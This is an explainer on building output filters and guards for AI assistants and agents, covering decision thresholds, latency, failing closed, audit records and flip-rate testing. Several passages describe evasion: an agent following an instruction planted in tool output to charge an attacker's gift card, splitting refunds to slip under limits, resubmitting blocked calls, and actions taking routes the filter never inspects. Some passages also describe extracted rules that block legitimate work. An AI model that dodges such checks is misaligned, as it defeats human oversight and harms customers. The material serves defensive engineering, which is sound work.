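# Designing output filters for AI systems: repeatable decisions, low delay, safe failure and audit records

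## What an output filter does and the four properties asked of it

An output filter inspects each thing an AI model produces, whether a message for a person or an instruction to another program, before it takes effect. The filter returns one of three decisions: allow, refuse (withhold the output) or escalate (send it to a person or to a stronger, slower check). Developers add filters because training a model to turn down harmful requests is not yet robust enough by itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an account of such work at Google DeepMind.

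Besides judging outputs well, a filter needs to make the same decision about the same output every time, decide quickly, block dangerous actions when it breaks down, and record what it decided.

### One reply and one tool call

An online shop might use an assistant built on a language model to write to customers and issue refunds. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model drafts a reply, and the surrounding software sends the draft to the filter with context such as the question and the customer's account details. If the draft gives a delivery date, the filter allows it and the customer receives it. If the draft contains another customer's home address, the filter refuses it and the shop's software sends a stock apology instead. If the draft contains an address that matches no account, the filter escalates it to a member of staff, who reviews it before anything is sent.

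A refund takes a different route, because language models act on other software through tool calls. The model writes out the name of a function and its arguments (here an order number, an amount and a card), and the surrounding program runs the function. The filter checks the call before the program runs it. It might allow a £30 refund to the card used for the order, refuse £30 to a card not on the order, and escalate a refund of £3,000. In both cases the filter has to act before the customer reads the address or the bank moves the money, because a refusal after that achieves nothing.

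Many systems also put a filter in front of the model to screen the user's request, and then the delays add up. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total as

$$L = T_{\text{pf}} + T_{\text{llm}} + T_{\text{rf}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

where the terms are the time for the prompt filter, the model, the response filter, and a network trip to each of the two filters if they run as separate services. The times add because the response filter has to wait for the model to finish. An output filter alone therefore costs the response-filter time plus one network trip. If those take 60 and 10 milliseconds and the model takes 2 seconds, the customer waits 2.07 seconds.

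### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Some filters return yes or no. Many return a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the apparent harm, and the operator chooses a threshold to turn it into a decision. One threshold allows two decisions, and adding a second allows a third. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to screen prompts. They let through prompts that score at or below the lower threshold, flag those at or above the upper one, and send the rest to a large language model for a second check. The same scheme works for outputs without changes.

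Suppose a filter scores 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, and flags those that score above a threshold of 0.5. It flags 18 of the harmful outputs and misses two, so its missed-harm rate is 10%. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless outputs, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, false alarms fall to 10 (about 1%), but the filter misses five harmful outputs (25%). Changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so reducing both requires a better filter. Because harmful outputs are rare, 49 of the 67 flags at the 0.5 threshold are mistaken, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

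Research papers call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. They also use recall, the share of harmful cases caught (90% at the first threshold), and precision, the share of flags that were right (18 of 67, or 27%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.41 here. It is useful for ranking filters but poor for choosing one, since missed harms and false alarms have different consequences. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately because a false block wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through.

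*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of filters on the input and output of a Claude model. With the filters, the system refused over 95% of attempts to trick it into giving out chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is close to a false-alarm rate but not identical, since some of the extra refusals may have been right.

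### Four ways of deciding

The simplest filters use fixed rules. A developer writes a condition, such as "no refund above £500" or "no string of sixteen digits", and ordinary code tests each output against it. Companies can write such conditions for tool calls in Open Policy Agent and Cedar, which *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists among current tools for controlling AI agents. Rules add almost no delay. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports an average of about 0.24 milliseconds for a check built mainly on text patterns, with 99% of calls finishing within about 0.4 milliseconds. However, rules catch only the cases that developers wrote conditions for.

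A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is trained to classify text or actions as acceptable or not, usually in one pass. *RealGuard* (2026) times several of them under the same conditions. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, took 29 milliseconds per input, and Qwen3Guard-Gen at the same size took 64. GuardReasoner, which writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before it gives a label, took 792 milliseconds. Its average F1 was 83.95 out of 100, while Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 82.82 when its labels were read strictly and 84.50 when they were read loosely. GuardReasoner therefore took more than ten times as long as Qwen3Guard-Gen with no clear gain in F1 on those tests. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a much smaller classifier that detects attacks on a model in about 50 milliseconds without a graphics processor. It is roughly 400 times faster than language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters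 on the same hardware, though those models reach a higher F1. New hardware may also change these times. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) estimates that the chip it proposes would make guard decisions in a millisecond or less, but nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

Probes avoid most of the computation that a second model would need. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, so it reuses work the main model has already done. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared, with similar accuracy, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs in the public versions of Gemini. Deferring to a language model on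 the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain lowered the error further. Anthropic researchers have studied the same arrangement, which engineers call a cascade. Probes also save memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measured 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes for a small model with probes attached, and 22.8 gigabytes when Llama Guard 3 ran in front of the model instead. Probes can fail on unfamiliar input, and those that Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts did badly on long ones. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet normally lacks.

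An LLM judge is a general language model that receives a written policy and an output and gives a decision, often after some reasoning. Operators can change what it forbids by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But judges are slow. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), they took between 1.5 and 5.9 seconds per prompt. The fastest, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 of 0.844, and the highest-scoring, GPT-5.1, reached 0.871 at about 4 seconds. The slowest was a model designed to be light, so a judge's delay has to be measured rather than inferred from its name. The distinction between judges and guard models is also no longer sharp. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a small trained guard that applies whatever policy it receives at run time. It took 11.55 seconds when it always reasoned and 7.45 when it reasoned only on some policies, with little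 loss of accuracy.

F1 scores from different papers can't be compared directly because the test sets differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* by attaching six filters to the same simulated household robot. Pure rules added practically no delay, trained classifiers added a modest amount, and filters that queried large language models added the most. Under one type of attack, a rule-based filter did not intervene at any point in about 80% of unsafe episodes, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, working from the text of the instruction, missed 38%. No filter was best on all three of safety, usefulness and speed.

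Products often combine several kinds of filter. LlamaFirewall pairs a detector for manipulated prompts with a check of an agent's behaviour against its stated goal and a scan of the code it writes. Microsoft Foundry applies checks both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool returns a result. Combining checks can add a lot of delay. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for chaining checks around a model, each default self-check is a complete call to a language model, so a request that passes needs three calls one after the other. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured a median delay of 14.14 seconds with the toolkit and 0.31 seconds without it. The share of attacks caught rose from 25% to 94.5% with the toolkit.

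### The four properties, defined

A filter is repeatable if the same output, in the same context, under the same version of the filter, always gets the same decision. Context is everything else the filter takes into account, so a repeatable filter can allow a £30 refund when it is the first of the day and flag it as suspicious when it is the fiftieth. The version includes the rules, the model's weights, the written policy, the thresholds and the settings. Changing any of them creates a new version, which may decide differently. Scores can vary between runs as long as the decision stays the same. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.71 and 0.73 lead to the same decision, but scores of 0.49 and 0.51 do not. The flip rate measures how far a filter is from being repeatable, as the share of identical cases that get a different decision when the filter runs again.

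Speed means keeping the delay the filter adds within a stated time budget for a stated percentage of requests. An average is not enough because it can hide long delays. If 98 out of 100 decisions take 50 milliseconds and two take 5 seconds, the average is 149 milliseconds, but one user in fifty waits 5 seconds. Engineers therefore usually state the budget at the 99th percentile, or p99, the delay that 99% of requests do not exceed, which is 5 seconds in this example. The NeMo Guardrails measurements were similarly split, with requests that the first check blocked taking about half a second and requests that passed taking 10 to 15 seconds.

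The third property is that the system takes no high-risk action unless the filter has reached a decision. A filter reaches no decision when it crashes, runs out of time, or returns something the surrounding program cannot interpret. A high-risk action is one whose harm would be severe or hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting data or giving dangerous instructions. Withholding the output when there is no decision is called failing closed, and letting it through unchecked is called failing open. The third property requires failing closed only for high-risk actions, so the shop in the example could still let a delivery date through during an outage.

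Finally, the filter records every decision in enough detail for someone else to explain and repeat it. This includes decisions to allow an output, because any harm the filter missed will be among the outputs it allowed. The filter also records cases where it failed to reach a decision.

### Their origin in computer security

Much of this is older than language models. In October 1972, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* reported to the United States Air Force on how to let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might be hostile, a problem the Air Force could not solve. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, the system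 always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big for anyone to verify.

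Output filters face the same three difficulties. The first requirement is hard for an LLM judge to meet, because the text it examines may contain instructions addressed to it. *GuardNet* lists its model's inability to follow instructions as an advantage. On constant invocation, Toyoda and colleagues observe that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. A filter on an agent's tool calls does nothing about a network connection that the agent's code opens directly. If the whole filter has to meet the third requirement, it can't include a guard model with billions of parameters. The code that holds an output back until an "allow" arrives can stay small, but it needs its own testing. Sharma and colleagues report that during trials of an early Anthropic filter, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had flagged the content.

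By 1975 computer security had two further principles that bear directly on filters. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Any shortcut that reuses an earlier answer is suspect, because the permissions may have changed since. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless there is a reason to permit it. E. L. Glaser, who later chaired the panel behind the Air Force study, had suggested this in 1965. The argument is that people are then more likely to notice faults. When a mechanism that grants permission goes wrong, it tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A faulty mechanism that looks for things to forbid tends to let them through, and normal use may never reveal the fault.

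Failing closed is the second of those principles applied to AI outputs. Record-keeping also has a precedent from that period, the idea that a reliable record of a breach could sometimes substitute for preventing it. Designers seldom relied on this because an intruder could erase the record. Speed was already a concern in 1972, when Anderson expected general-purpose systems to need checks built into hardware. Repeatability hardly came up, because looking up a permission in a table gives the same answer each time. It became a practical concern only when learned models came into use for these decisions.

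### Accuracy is a separate matter

A filter can have all four properties and still make wrong decisions. The pattern rules in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* misidentified a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number as payment card numbers and blocked both. Such a rule will block the same order reference every time, in well under a millisecond, which keeps it from the customer. The program around the rule can withhold the output if the rule crashes and can log the rule's name with each block. On a deliberately difficult test set, 73% of the blocks made by the paper's rules were correct, and the rules caught 69% of the real violations.

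Repeatability does make an error like this easier to find, because the error recurs and the log identifies the rule that caused it. A prose explanation in the record offers less assurance than it seems to. The system in *RealGuard* can explain any of its decisions on request, but the paper includes a case in which a fluent explanation supports a wrong decision.

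## Sorting outputs by risk and writing the decision rules

Designing a filter starts with listing what the system can say or do and deciding how much checking each item needs. This comes before choosing a model because it narrows the options. For example, if a reply can be delayed by only a tenth of a second, an LLM judge that takes several seconds is too slow.

### Three levels of risk

An action's risk depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it and how much it affects. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small models that hand difficult steps to larger ones, sorts tool calls into four tiers on this basis. Searching a calendar is in the lowest tier because it changes nothing. Drafting an email is in the second, sending it to someone outside the company is in the third, and permanently deleting a file is in the highest. A call's tier depends on its arguments as well as the tool's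 name, because the same tool may read one record or export all of them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses a finer scale of twelve classes and treats moving funds as irreversible. It also warns that several agents can together carry out an action that none could alone. One agent can do something similar by splitting an action up, since six £500 refunds move as much money as one £3,000 refund. A refund limit therefore has to apply to the customer's total over a period as well as the amount in the current call.

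Three risk levels are enough for the online shop. The p99 time budgets below are invented starting points and cover only the automatic checks.

| Level | Type of check | Time budget | Default on failure | Record detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply, such as a delivery date | Fixed rules for text patterns, then a probe or small guard model | 100 ms | Send the reply and check it later | Decision, score, filter version and a link to the stored text |
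| Reversible action, such as a new delivery address | Fixed rules on the call and the account, then a guard model | 300 ms | Hold and retry, then refuse | As above, plus the arguments and the account data used |
| High-risk action, such as a large refund | Fixed rules, then an LLM judge, then a person if the result is uncertain | 5 s, before any human review | Refuse, or hold for a person | Everything needed to repeat the decision, including the judge's full input and output and the reviewer's reason |

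Ordinary code can usually work out the risk level of a tool call from the tool, its arguments and the state of the account. State matters because it can change how easily an action is reversed. For example, a new delivery address is easy to reverse until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but much harder afterwards. Unclassified tools should stay in the top risk level until someone classifies them.

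Replies are harder to sort by risk because the harm is in the text. The shop can't tell that a draft contains another customer's address until the draft is checked. It can still use what it knows beforehand. For example, it can apply a stricter check when the model's input included customer records than when the model was answering a question about shoe sizes. Any reply that a check identifies as disclosing private data or giving dangerous instructions moves to the top risk level.

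Some systems let users set the levels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web freely, notifies the user when it drafts an email, and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible. It suggests that the system could learn to stop asking about actions the user always approves. That is reasonable for web searches but risky for payments, because a long run of approvals may only show that the user has stopped reading the requests. People who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue.

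### The shop's daily traffic

Suppose the shop's assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, made up of 980,000 replies, 19,000 reversible account changes and 1,000 large refunds (those above £500). These and all later figures for the shop are invented. If 100 outputs are harmful and the filter catches 90% of them, it raises 90 correct flags. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless outputs, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, for a total of about 1,090 flags a day, of which 8% are correct.

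Suppose the shop escalates 0.2% of its outputs to human reviewers, which covers the 1,090 flags and about 900 borderline cases. At three minutes each, those 2,000 outputs take 100 hours a day to review, which requires about 17 people reviewing for six hours each.

Sorting by risk helps the shop use those hours well. A false-alarm rate of 1% on replies would produce about 9,800 mistaken flags and 490 hours of work. A rate of 5% on large refunds would produce about 50 mistaken flags and 2.5 hours of work. The shop can therefore set a much stricter threshold for large refunds than for replies. It could send all 1,000 large refunds to staff, although that would use half of the 100 hours.

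*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk tier. When the queue exceeds that limit, the operator slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. The framework also recommends adding known-bad outputs to the queue to measure whether reviewers catch them. The shop would need such a test, because a reviewer who approved all 1,090 flags without reading them would be right 92% of the time.

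### Writing a fixed rule

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate, their term for a fixed rule that runs before a tool call, as a function

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The function is pure, meaning its answer depends only on those three inputs and it changes nothing. If a rule depends on the date, the developer passes the date in as part of the state, so rerunning the rule next month gives the original result.

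The shop's refund rule might check that the order belongs to the customer, that the card was used to pay for the order, and that total refunds do not exceed the price. Suppose the assistant proposes a £620 refund on a £700 order, and the customer has already received £100 back. Total refunds would be £720, so the rule rejects the call.

The state has to come from a source that the model can't change just by claiming something. If a customer claims, or the model writes, that a manager has approved a refund, the rule should check for the approval in the shop's database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tool calls, using a filter written in Lean, a language for programs and mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, an agent follows an instruction planted in a tool's output and tries to charge an attacker's gift card. The filter refuses the call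 because the card is not on the account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange.

Missing data can also make a rule approve the wrong call. For example, "refuse if the order has already been refunded" will approve a second refund if the refund field is empty and the code reads an empty field as "no". LeanGuard treats a missing value as an error, and it allows a call only if every relevant part of the policy runs without an error. It also records an approved call before the tool runs, so if the payment service doesn't respond, a retry can't issue the same refund while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

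### Precedence and the review band

When there is more than one rule, the order of evaluation matters, because a broad permission such as "allow refunds for gold members" could cancel a narrow prohibition on refunds to new cards if it is checked first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* puts deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever is left to a person. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, likewise applies fixed safety checks before the rules that users set. LeanGuard gets the same result without depending on order. It permits a call only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies.

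A prohibition should also override a model's classification. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example that the workflow software company updated in August 2026, shows how to write this. A language model classifies text as safe, review or block, and ordinary code then checks the text for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses. A match changes the verdict to block, and the rules can never make a verdict less strict. In the sample run, the model classifies an advertisement as safe, the code blocks it for containing an email address, and the stored result includes both the model's reasoning and the rule's.

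With this one-way precedence, text that manipulates the model's output can't release a payment that a rule forbids. Temporal's order calls the model even when a rule would have settled the case. Running the rules first avoids that call but leaves no model output to compare with the rule's result. Avoiding the call probably matters more for the shop's replies, while the comparison probably matters more for its 1,000 large refunds.

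The shop uses the model's score to handle the cases that the rules leave open. Suppose the rules reject 60 of the 1,000 large refunds and an LLM judge scores the other 940. The shop allows the 800 that score below 0.2, refuses the 20 that score above 0.9, and sends the 120 in between to staff, whose review takes six hours. Staff time limits how wide this middle range can be. The range also reduces the effect of noise in the scores, because a refund near one edge may move in or out of review between runs but is unlikely to switch from allowed to refused.

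*Think Before You Act* (2026) divides the checks more finely. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change, and gives a probability for each answer. The system treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower, so uncertain cases pass. It returns a flagged call to the agent for correction up to twice, then runs the agent's next proposal without checking it. This suits the paper's aim of helping agents complete tasks, but for large refunds the shop would have to send uncertain cases to a person and refuse the call when the correction attempts run out.

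### Tests of rule gates on agents

Most of these systems have results on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. In its airline tasks, the booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of a small model's failures on these tasks were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

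The four added gates covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent had not read. With them, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the model completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. On tasks where a gate intervened, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

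The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly when judged against the benchmark's reference solutions, while only two of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. The developer therefore has to check each rule's blocks separately. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. Gates brought no improvement in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce much of the policy.

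Writing rules by hand is slow, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract them from the written policy. Automatic checks against the list of tools and their arguments found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail. For example, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication. Another rule would have required a customer's confirmation just to look up a flight.

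With the repaired rules in place, policy violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls in the airline tasks, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline baseline drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy's confirmation clause. Each decision took microseconds. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt an alternative that consults a language model before each change, which lengthened the runs by 74%.

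They also describe a test the shop could copy. Before switching on a rule, they replay it over recordings of successful runs in which the agent worked without a filter. A rule that would have refused most of the calls in those runs is probably faulty. In a development exercise, the replay caught a rule that had passed the structural checks but would have refused 95.9% of those calls.

Rules that work as intended can still refuse legitimate requests. On a banking test with planted instructions, the NOMOS rules cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. One rule allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, so it also refused a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The drop was larger with LeanGuard when agents had permission only to read data. On a second benchmark, they completed 12.5%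 of harmless tasks, down from 53.1% without the filter, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%.

How a filter refuses a call also affects what the agent does next. On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues found that unguarded agents made at least 33 state-changing calls that their policy forbade, while guarded agents made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the filter simply refused, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop to 70.9% is small enough to be chance. Agents also retried blocked calls less often when they received the hint. Filtering tool calls does not prevent harmful text in replies to customers.

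*Think Before You Act* combines code with a model's answers and reports uneven results. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. In the airline tasks, it rose for four agents and fell for two.

### Whether rules and models miss the same cases

Developers combine a rule layer and a model, assuming that one will catch what the other misses. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same cases, together they still miss 10%, the same as either would alone.

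In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often two filters miss the same harmful action. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The filters were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did (7 of 560). Two judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did (29 of 560).

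Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same result:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Here *P* is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge counted as about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge together, *n* is about 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

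A team that already has one LLM judge would probably gain more from adding rules than from adding a second judge, provided the rules suit its traffic. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud systems, which they were not written to cover. Yang could not establish that the errors were independent, and nobody in the study tried to evade the filter. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

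Stacking also adds false alarms, because an alarm from either layer stops the output. If the shop added a second check that wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of outputs, false alarms would double to about 2,000 a day.

The study's results also depend on whether "escalate" counts as catching a harmful case. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful cases to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases count as caught and 9.8% if they don't, and this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. The 1.4% figure applies only if somebody reviews the case before the action runs. If the shop's reviewers go home at six, the software has to hold an escalated refund until morning.

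### Actions that never reach the filter

These figures cover only the actions that the filter inspects. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find out which actions those are. They list 15 ways an agent can act, such as calling a tool over the network, starting another program or handing a job to a scheduler. They compare eight arrangements, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

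To test a setup, guardscope replays a fixed set of actions through real agent software while a separate sensor records what happens in the kernel. It then compares the sensor's record with the filter's own log. An action counts as checked if it passed through the filter, as bypassed if it took effect without passing through the filter, and as prevented if something else, such as a network block, stopped it.

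A gateway in front of networked tools is guaranteed to check only one of the 15 routes. Adding the agent software's own permission system controlled all the tool calls in the test, but eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections, still took effect unchecked. Five routes bypass every arrangement outside the kernel. Enforcement in the kernel could in principle cover 13 routes, but the product tested missed all seven tool calls. Kernel records contain file paths and network addresses but not the content of a call, so a kernel control could not apply a refund limit. The tests covered only four of the 15 routes, and the findings for the rest come from analysis of the designs.

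Gaps can also exist inside a product that appears to cover everything. AISIX is a gateway that passes traffic between applications and AI models and filters it. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for AISIX, states that no filter runs on the gateway's file routes, whatever the operator has configured. An uploaded or downloaded file passes through unread, even if the filter would refuse the same text in a chat message. The usage records don't show that the check was skipped, and an operator who sets the filter to fail closed gets no warning that it never runs on files.

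The same documentation lists other ways to lose coverage by accident. A filter attached to one model does not run on requests that reach the model through a group, unless the operator also attaches the filter to the group. AISIX also accepts an unattached filter as a valid configuration and logs one warning, but the filter inspects nothing.

Before each measurement, guardscope sends an action that the policy must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. The shop could run the same test on every route after each software change. It could also compare the filter's log with an outside count. If the bank's records show 1,012 large refunds in a day and the filter approved 1,000, twelve took a route that the filter doesn't cover.

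By then the money has gone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting harm afterwards is not enough when it is both severe and irreversible. It calls for a barrier that the agent has no permission to cross, or a separate route with its own authorisation. The shop could have its payment service reject any large refund without the filter's approval, so a large refund sent by an overlooked route would fail.

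## Measuring how often a filter contradicts itself

A fixed rule needs only one test per case, but an LLM judge may allow a refund and later refuse an identical one. A team can measure the judge's flip rate by sending the same outputs through the filter several times and counting the decisions that differ.

### The repeat-run test

The team first saves a fixed set of outputs, each with everything else the filter reads, such as the customer's question and the account data. If the test looked up the account again on each run, a change in the account could alter the decision and make the filter look inconsistent.

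The set has to include borderline cases. If a filter refuses an output with probability *p*, two runs give different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% for an output it refuses half the time and about 2% for one it refuses 99% of the time. A set of obvious cases would therefore give almost any filter a flip rate near zero. The shop could take borderline cases from refunds that scored close to 0.2 or 0.9, the edges of its review band, and from cases where two staff members disagreed.

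The team then runs the whole set several times with its production settings. Temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, strongly affects how often a judge contradicts itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older GPT judges had flip rates of 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. The load on the machines should also resemble production, because other requests can slightly change a model's arithmetic.

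Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five runs. The flip rate of one item is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts, and the filter's flip rate is the average over all items. With two possible decisions, an output that the filter refuses in *k* of *R* runs has the flip rate

$$f = \frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

Suppose the shop runs 20 draft refunds through its judge five times, which gives ten pairs of runs per draft. The judge allows ten drafts every time and refuses six every time. The other four vary:

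| Draft | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Differing pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse | refuse | 4 |
| B | allow | refuse | refuse | allow | allow | 6 |
| C | refuse | refuse | allow | allow | refuse | 6 |
| D | allow | allow | allow | refuse | allow | 4 |

These drafts produce 20 differing pairs out of 200 in the whole set, so the flip rate is 10%. Ayyagari splits this figure into the share of items that ever vary (here 20%) and the average flip rate among them (here 50%). If a filter's decisions are nearly random on a few outputs, the shop can send those outputs to staff. That would not work if the decisions varied slightly on many outputs. The share of items that ever vary rises with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

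Every run in the table refuses two of the four drafts, and therefore eight of the 20 overall. A chart of the refusal rate would show a steady 40%, although the judge's decisions on a fifth of the drafts change between runs. Ayyagari found the same pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers from ten models with reference answers. Its flip rate over ten runs was 4.9% on one benchmark and 5.3% on another, yet no model's overall win or loss against the reference changed. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had judges pick the safer of two replies in 2,303 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on a rerun, while the win rates moved by only 0.5%. The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and Ayyagari's assessed quality rather than safety, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in any filter's average.

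### Intervals, directions and unreadable answers

The ten pairs for one draft come from the same five decisions, so they are not independent. The confidence interval therefore has to treat each draft as one observation. In the example, the flip rates of the 20 drafts have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the standard error is 0.21/√20, or 4.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. Treating the 200 pairs as independent would give 6% to 14%, which is too narrow. With 500 drafts and the same spread, the interval would be about 8% to 12%.

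When only a few outputs vary, a bootstrap is safer than this formula. The team randomly draws a new set of the same size from the outputs, with replacement, and recalculates the flip rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this 10,000 times. When they also increased the reruns from three to six, no judge's flip rate moved by more than 0.4 percentage points. Adding outputs therefore probably helps more than adding runs. However, a test with only a few runs can still miss rare flips. If an output gets the other decision in 5% of runs, a five-run test has a 77% chance of finding no change.

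A set with many borderline cases also overstates the flip rate in ordinary traffic. Suppose clear cases flip 0.5% of the time and borderline ones 12%. A set with equal numbers of each has a flip rate of 6.25%, but if only a tenth of real traffic is borderline, the real rate is 1.65%. The shop should report the two groups separately and weight them by their share of traffic to estimate the overall rate.

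The direction of a flip also matters, because a wrong "allow" on a large refund loses money and a wrong "refuse" annoys a customer. Between identical runs the two directions tend to balance, so the team compares each decision with a reference, either a human label or the majority decision across the runs. The majority decision is "refuse" for drafts A and C and "allow" for B and D. The judge allows A or C three times and refuses B or D three times. Both rates are 3 in 100 decisions. Flips into and out of "escalate" need separate counts, since most of them take a few minutes of staff time.

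Flips from refuse to allow matter more when an agent resubmits a blocked call. If the judge refuses draft A with probability 0.8 each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Some responses contain no readable decision. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24% of one judge's responses had this problem, and requiring a fixed format almost eliminated it. Leaving these responses out can make a filter look much more stable than it is. The test should count each one as the action the surrounding program would take in production. For a large refund, that means refusing it or holding it for a person to review.

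Stored answers can hide flips too. If the service saves a response and returns it when the same text arrives again, the test doesn't get a new verdict from the judge. Ayyagari suggests adding a meaningless string to each prompt to prevent this, but that could itself cause flips, because Weng and colleagues found that irrelevant additions to a policy change some verdicts. Turning off the storage is better where the provider allows it.

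### Flip rates when nothing changes

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 user requests and 200 emails to a range of filters three times each, unchanged. The filters checked the requests for harm and the emails for phishing. Both tasks were input checks, so rates of self-contradiction may differ for a model's outputs. The filters included LLM judges, Llama Guard 3 and Jev, a "typed" judge from TypeSafe AI. The developer defines questions in advance, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

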